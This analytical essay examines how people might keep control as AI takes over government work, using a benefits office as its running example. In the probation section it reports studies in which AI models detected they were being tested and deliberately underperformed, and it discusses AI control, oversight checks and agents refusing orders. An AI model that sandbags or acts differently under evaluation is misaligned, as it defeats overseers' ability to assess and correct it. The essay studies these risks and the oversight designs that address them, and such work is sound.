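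Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect depends on the period. Foreign companies took much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth had made transitions to democracy less likely since then, but not before. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the money goes straight to the ruler. Profits from AI go to companies first, so a government would have to tax them. That gives the companies leverage over the government, but it doesn't obviously give citizens any.

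Irwin and colleagues propose that governments adopt a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models, before those governments lose interest in their citizens. The tax could replace lost revenue, but it would also make a state's finances more like those of an oil state. The researchers are wrong, however, that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and services, so people there can live fairly comfortably under a government they have little power to remove.

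Norway is a more hopeful case. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But one country is weak evidence, and Norway still needs its people to pay taxes and staff its hospitals. Every oil state needs at least soldiers, officials and engineers. Oil states show what can happen when a government needs less tax from its citizens, but full automation would also remove its need for their work. The disagreement over oil gives us reason to doubt that oil revenue automatically causes political decline, but it can't rule out a stronger effect when governments no longer need people's work either.

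### Can rights outlast usefulness?

Mohseni compares people to the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike those animals, people can own land, sue and vote. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people could live on income from what they own if everyone, including AI, accepts the same law. For example, if people held all the shares in AI companies, they could still receive the profits after losing every job.

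That would protect owners better than everyone else, and many people own very little. Wealth also doesn't guarantee influence. Kulveit and colleagues mention an essay by Beren Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Mohseni adds that somebody has to enforce the law. If AI systems do it, people depend on those systems' goals, and if a few people control the systems, everyone else depends on those few.

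This reply shows that rights need enforcement, which has always been true. The law protects small children's property, which they couldn't defend themselves, because adults are willing to enforce it. Voters could likewise keep protecting one another after AI has taken their jobs, as long as the police, the courts and the AI they use still answer to voters. So it matters whether people secure their rights over these enforcers before losing their economic leverage, because afterwards they will have less to bargain with.

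AI may also remain a tool with no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to stay subservient, however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. Mohseni answers that his model would then describe a bargain with the people who control the AI, and α would measure how much they care about everyone else. That political problem is more familiar and probably easier, since those people can be prosecuted or voted out as long as other institutions still work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI having its own goals either, because managers and ministers who follow ordinary incentives could hand over the work anyway.

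Even an AI with its own goals might leave people alone. The writer Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. The argument fails if people and the AI want the same land and energy, because the AI could then make people poorer just by outbidding them.

A more general criticism is that handing over work need not mean losing power for good. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take permanent disempowerment seriously but want separate support for each step towards it. They argue that delegation alone is not enough, because people may keep the right to decide, a way to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If the six premises of Kulveit and colleagues were independent and each 80% likely to be true,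 the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. This is a caution about long arguments rather than an estimate of the risk, because the premises aren't independent and people could lose power in other ways.

A benefits office that has handed every decision to software can still go back to human decisions if it keeps its records, employs a few trained clerks and can cancel its contract at a month's notice. An office that has dismissed everyone who understood the rules and can't read its own files without the supplier is close to the permanent loss that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, though parliament could still pay for a new office. Kulveit and colleagues fear that parliament might by then have no reason to do so. They think people can still intervene, but they also think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

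## How could a hybrid organisation be built so that people keep control?

Nobody has a tested plan for keeping people in control of a whole economy, but the managers of a single office can decide what its software may do on its own and who can stop it. Most proposals for such rules borrow methods that organisations already use with people they can't fully trust. Each method works on software only where the software resembles staff in the way the method depends on.

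### Software on probation

Organisations usually control a machine by testing it against a specification before they accept it, and afterwards they check mainly for wear. Danzig argues that this isn't enough for AI, which may change or meet situations that no test covered. He would treat it more like a junior official. An employer trains and tests a new official, puts her on probation, audits her work, and then widens her duties or removes her. Supervisors would likewise give an AI its powers only conditionally and review its record for as long as they used it.

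At the benefits office, the software might start with renewals for pensioners whose income rarely changes, while clerks decide the same claims separately. As with an audit, 300 claims without a serious error would suggest an error rate below 1%, but showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such claims, or 1,000 hours of the clerks' work. A good record on pensioners' claims is also weak evidence about how the software would handle claims from self-employed parents, so it needs a new trial each time its duties widen. Each new version of the model needs one too, since it may behave differently from the version tested.

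Probation has less effect on software than on a person. A new official behaves well partly because she wants to keep her job and stay out of prison. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose, so the office can't count on deterring it and can only find its faults and withdraw it. Those faults may be hard to find. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), cites experiments in which leading AI models detected that they were being tested, or deliberately underperformed. The office should therefore judge the software on real claims and give it no sign of which ones clerks will check.

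Danzig argues by analogy and does not report a trial. He also complains that far more is spent on AI than on training the people who will regulate it. A ministry that bought the software but trained nobody to judge its record would not really be keeping it on probation.

### Machines that check machines

Developers shape how AI models behave largely by having people rate their answers and training the models to earn higher ratings. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which relies on roles, norms and mutual checks, as courts and markets do. Each branch of government would have AI systems built around values such as equity or due process, and would use them to audit the systems of other branches and of companies. A court's AI might check whether a ministry's risk scores meet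 constitutional standards.

Under this proposal, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals would run its own auditing system over all of the office's refusals, including those nobody appealed. During Robodebt, Australian tribunal members overturned debts based on averaged income one at a time, while the department went on applying the rule to everyone else. An auditing system might have shown them early on that thousands of debts came from the same calculation, but they would still have needed the power to suspend the rule.

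Evans and colleagues argue that the branches of government should audit each other, but that doesn't settle what happens when two branches' AI systems disagree. If the tribunal's system flags 500 refusals as faulty and the ministry's system classes them all as sound, people keep control only if the dispute goes to a person with the authority to decide it. The essay doesn't test the idea, which would be hard to test on a small scale because the checks depend on whole branches of government being independent.

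### Separate duties, separate files

Waites tried something similar in a single document-writing system. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from source documents. Another, the Corroborator, checks the draft's claims against those sources. A third, the Critic, never sees the sources. It judges whether the draft would satisfy a reader who has only the text, and gives a score out of 100. Drafts go back to the Composer until the Corroborator finds no unsupported claim and the Critic's score reaches the required level, typically 85.

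Separation of duties is easier to enforce on software than on people. Human organisations separate duties too, but they depend on staff to keep the rules, and a reviewer who should not know an author's name can look it up. The Critic can't open the sources, whatever its instructions are, because the program gives it no function for doing so.

The system completed 69% of the 474 writing tasks it attempted, at an average cost of $0.29 per completed task. The Corroborator flagged 381 of 733 documents (52%) as containing at least one unsupported claim. In 98 tasks with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last.

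One task was impossible because the Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of research using only a list of search results. It invented some themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. Two attempts later it produced a plain bibliography, which scored 28. When it refused to invent anything and suggested four alternatives, it scored 85.

These results don't show that separating the duties caused the improvement. Waites didn't compare the system with a single agent that did all the jobs, or with agents that could open the sources but were told not to, though he proposes both experiments. The Critic awarded the scores itself, so the rise may partly reflect the Composer adapting to the Critic's scoring. Waites treats the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of careful checking, but random decisions would produce a similar split. He also says that nobody had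 instructed the system to refuse the impossible task, although the Composer's instructions told it not to make things up. All the agents used one family of models, and a person supervised them throughout.

In the benefits office, one agent could draft each decision and another could compare every stated fact with the claimant's file. A third could see only the letter and the law, and judge whether the letter gave adequate reasons. It would object to "you did not provide sufficient evidence" even if the file contained good grounds for refusal. For people to keep control, cases on which the agents disagreed would have to go to a clerk rather than be settled by the agents.

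Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, warn against copying human organisation charts without adapting them, partly because AI agents don't consistently keep to their assigned roles in long exchanges. They describe dividing the work either by field of knowledge, like doctors from different departments who pool their opinions, or by step, like stations on an assembly line. Specialists can debate a hard case, while a fixed sequence of steps makes it easier to trace a fault and enforce a rule. An office that must explain its refusals to a tribunal therefore has good reason to divide the work by step, though the argument rests on examples rather than a comparison of the two designs.

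Xian and colleagues also point out that directors oversee a company's staff, whereas the creators of an agent platform oversee its agents. An office that rents its agents would therefore need a contract that gives it the power to inspect and stop them.

### Ten reviewers or one?

Adding checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose the drafting agent makes the wrong decision on 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and each checking agent misses 10% of those errors. If two checkers miss errors independently, both miss the same error 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so ten errors get through. If they always miss the same errors, the second checker finds nothing new, and 100 get through. The table adds a case in between, where half of the errors each checker misses are missed by all of them.

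| Number of checkers | Wrong decisions that get through if misses are independent | If half of each checker's misses are shared | If all misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | Practically none | 50 | 100 |

Ten reviewers with the same faults may be no more useful than one. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) argues that five agents with the same model, instructions and sources may be less diverse than two with different models and independent evidence. He simulated 8,000 office tasks and compared groups of agents with a single agent. The success rate was 24 percentage points lower for a committee that debated in ordinary language and 19 points higher for agents that worked from a shared record. Liu built the costs and the effects of shared errors into the simulation, so these figures illustrate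 his argument but don't measure real systems.

He also ran a small test with commercial models. A single agent succeeded in all 12 runs, and a chain of agents that planned, solved, reviewed and combined the work succeeded in 10. With weaker open-source models, the single agent succeeded in four of eight runs and the chain in five. The test was too small to prove much, but it gives no reason to assume that a reviewing agent always helps.

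An office can measure how often its two checkers miss the same errors. It could plant 200 known errors among ordinary claims and give all the claims to both checkers. If each checker misses 20 errors and their misses are independent, about two errors would get past both. If 18 get past both, the second checker catches only two of the errors that the first missed.

A person can be a useful second checker even if she is worse at the job than the software. Suppose a clerk misses 40% of faults, far more than a checking agent does, but her misses are unrelated to the agent's. If the agent let through 100 wrong decisions, she would catch 60 of them. An identical copy of the agent would catch none, because it would miss the same faults.

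Reviewers would not have time to read every claim the agent passed. It would have passed 9,100, which at twenty minutes each would take about 3,000 hours to read, and ten reviewers have 1,200 hours a month. A model from another supplier could read them all cheaply, but it may miss some of the same errors if its developer trained it on much the same text. The office might therefore use a second model on every claim and have its reviewers read only the kinds that both models handle badly.

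### What to hand over and what to keep

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for deciding which tasks to delegate to an AI agent or a person. In their account, whoever delegates must not only divide up the work but also settle who has the authority to act and who answers for the result. The limits on that authority should be stricter when nobody can undo what the agent does.

A wrong approval at the benefits office is usually easier to correct than a wrong refusal, because a claimant without an income may lose her flat before anyone hears her appeal. The office could let the software approve claims alone but allow only a clerk to refuse one or stop a payment. If 3,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims looked like refusals, deciding them from scratch would take 1,000 of the reviewers' 1,200 hours. People would then make the decisions that could do the most harm, with enough time for each. A person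 would also need to approve any later demand for repayment, since the Australian and Dutch authorities did much of their damage by reclaiming money they had already paid.

Another of their rules is to delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result. If nobody can, the delegator should divide the task into smaller parts until somebody can check each one. Under this rule, software can read figures from a payslip, because a clerk can compare them with the original. It is much harder to verify whether two people are living as a couple, so clerks would still decide that.

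A manager who wants to automate the question anyway can replace it with an easier one, such as whether both names are on the lease. Every answer would then pass verification, but some couples and flatmates would get the wrong decision. So the rule protects claimants only if somebody checks that the verifiable task is still the right one.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry about agents that carry out any request that doesn't set off a safety filter. Like an employee, such an agent has a zone of indifference, a range of orders it follows without question. When agents pass work along a chain, a small misunderstanding can travel all the way down. The researchers want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person about it. If the benefits software did this on 5% of claims, clerks would have 500 questions a month. At two minutes each, that is under 17 hours of work, which the office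 can manage if the questions are good.

The paper lists preserving human skills among the goals that a delegator may weigh against cost, speed and quality. To preserve their skills, each of the ten reviewers could decide 40 ordinary claims a month without the software's help. This would take about 133 hours in total, and the reviewers would have just enough time for it alongside the 1,000 hours spent on refusals. It is unknown whether 40 claims each would be enough, since clerks used to decide about 450 each. If the software separately decided the same 400 claims, disagreements would also reveal possible errors by the reviewers or the software.

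This framework has not been tested. Its rules on authority and verification look the easiest to adopt, since an office can write them into its procedures without waiting for better AI.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would make the agent itself a check on the people who command it. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government, should serve their principals only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their principals more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

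An AI henchman could be more dangerous than a human accomplice because it has no selfish reason to betray its principal. A prosecutor can offer a human accomplice a lighter sentence in return for evidence, but has nothing similar to offer an AI agent. The principal may also be able to erase the agent's memory. If a government replaced its staff with such agents, it would also lose people who might refuse an outrageous order.

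*Law-Following AI* proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. The agents would read statutes and judgments and reason about them as lawyers do, rather than follow a few rules coded by programmers. Fines and lawsuits could discourage companies from using agents that would break the law for them, but legal immunities often protect governments from being sued. A government department would therefore have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that agents must do so even when someone tells them to break it.

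A law-following agent might have helped in one of the two benefits scandals. If it had agreed with the Australian government's lawyers about income averaging, it would have refused to raise the debts, which would have protected people who never appealed. But it would probably have applied the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, because the highest Dutch court for benefits cases accepted that rule for years.

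If a section of the benefits law is unclear, copies of one agent would probably all read it the same way, so a mistake could affect every claimant. A group of 22 clerks may read it in several ways, and a tribunal can see the difference.

The evidence so far is more about whether AI agents can apply the law than whether they will obey it. *Law-Following AI* cites a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly 82% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but an agent that can work out what the law requires may still not do it. The article says it is unclear how well the systems on the market follow the law, and it leaves open which laws agents should obey and how much legal risk they may take. More than forty scholars discussed such questions at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026)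 summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

### Faster than an appeal

Armies and civil services had decades or centuries to develop ways of controlling people, but Danzig expects that there will be much less time to do the same for machines. People inside an office also have less time to correct a decision after it is made.

Suppose the benefits office applies a new rule to 100,000 existing awards, and the tribunal takes six months to decide the first appeal. Clerks reassessing 10,000 awards a month would have done 60,000 by then, so the office could still correct any mistake before reassessing the other 40,000. Software could reassess all 100,000 overnight. If it wrongly stopped 2% of the payments, 2,000 people would go without their payments for six months before the tribunal decided the first appeal.

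The office could slow the software down. If it applied the rule to 1,000 awards and waited for the first appeals, the mistake would affect about 20 people. It could also keep paying everyone until the tribunal had heard their appeals, which would cost money when the refusal turned out to be right. Or it could set the software to stop applying a rule once the tribunal had overturned, say, three decisions for the same reason. Each delay gives up some of the speed the ministry bought the software for, so managers have a reason to remove it unless the law requires it.

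### Who can still change the result?

Agents can record every step they take, which makes them easier to investigate than people, whose memories fade. Liu wants an agent's work to reach people with evidence attached, and wants clear rules about which decisions a person must make. Although a record can help a tribunal a year later, it can't help this month's claimant unless someone with the power to act reads it in time.

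| Design | People can change outcomes if | It only records what happened if |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | A supervisor can take claims away from the software | Supervisors report errors, but the contract keeps the software running |
| Mutual audits between branches | A tribunal can suspend a rule when an audit finds a fault | The systems only send each other reports |
| Separate duties among agents | A clerk decides the claims on which agents disagree | The agents settle every disagreement and store the drafts |
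| Delegation rules | Only a clerk can refuse a claim or stop a payment | A clerk receives a list of refusals afterwards |
| Law-following agents | A refused order goes to a judge or official who can rule on it | The agent notes its objection and carries out the order |

A law-following agent that refuses an order can prevent harm even if nobody reviews the refusal, but then the agent holds the power. Having a judge review the refusal returns that power to a person. The official who gave the order must also be unable to replace the agent with a more obedient one.

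Any power to stop the software depends on what happens to claims once it stops. Ten reviewers can decide only 3,600 claims a month from scratch, so the other 6,400 claimants would have to wait. A director who faces that queue may leave faulty software running. She could stop it more freely if the office had agreed beforehand that existing payments would continue during a stoppage, and that clerks would first decide the claims of people with no other income.
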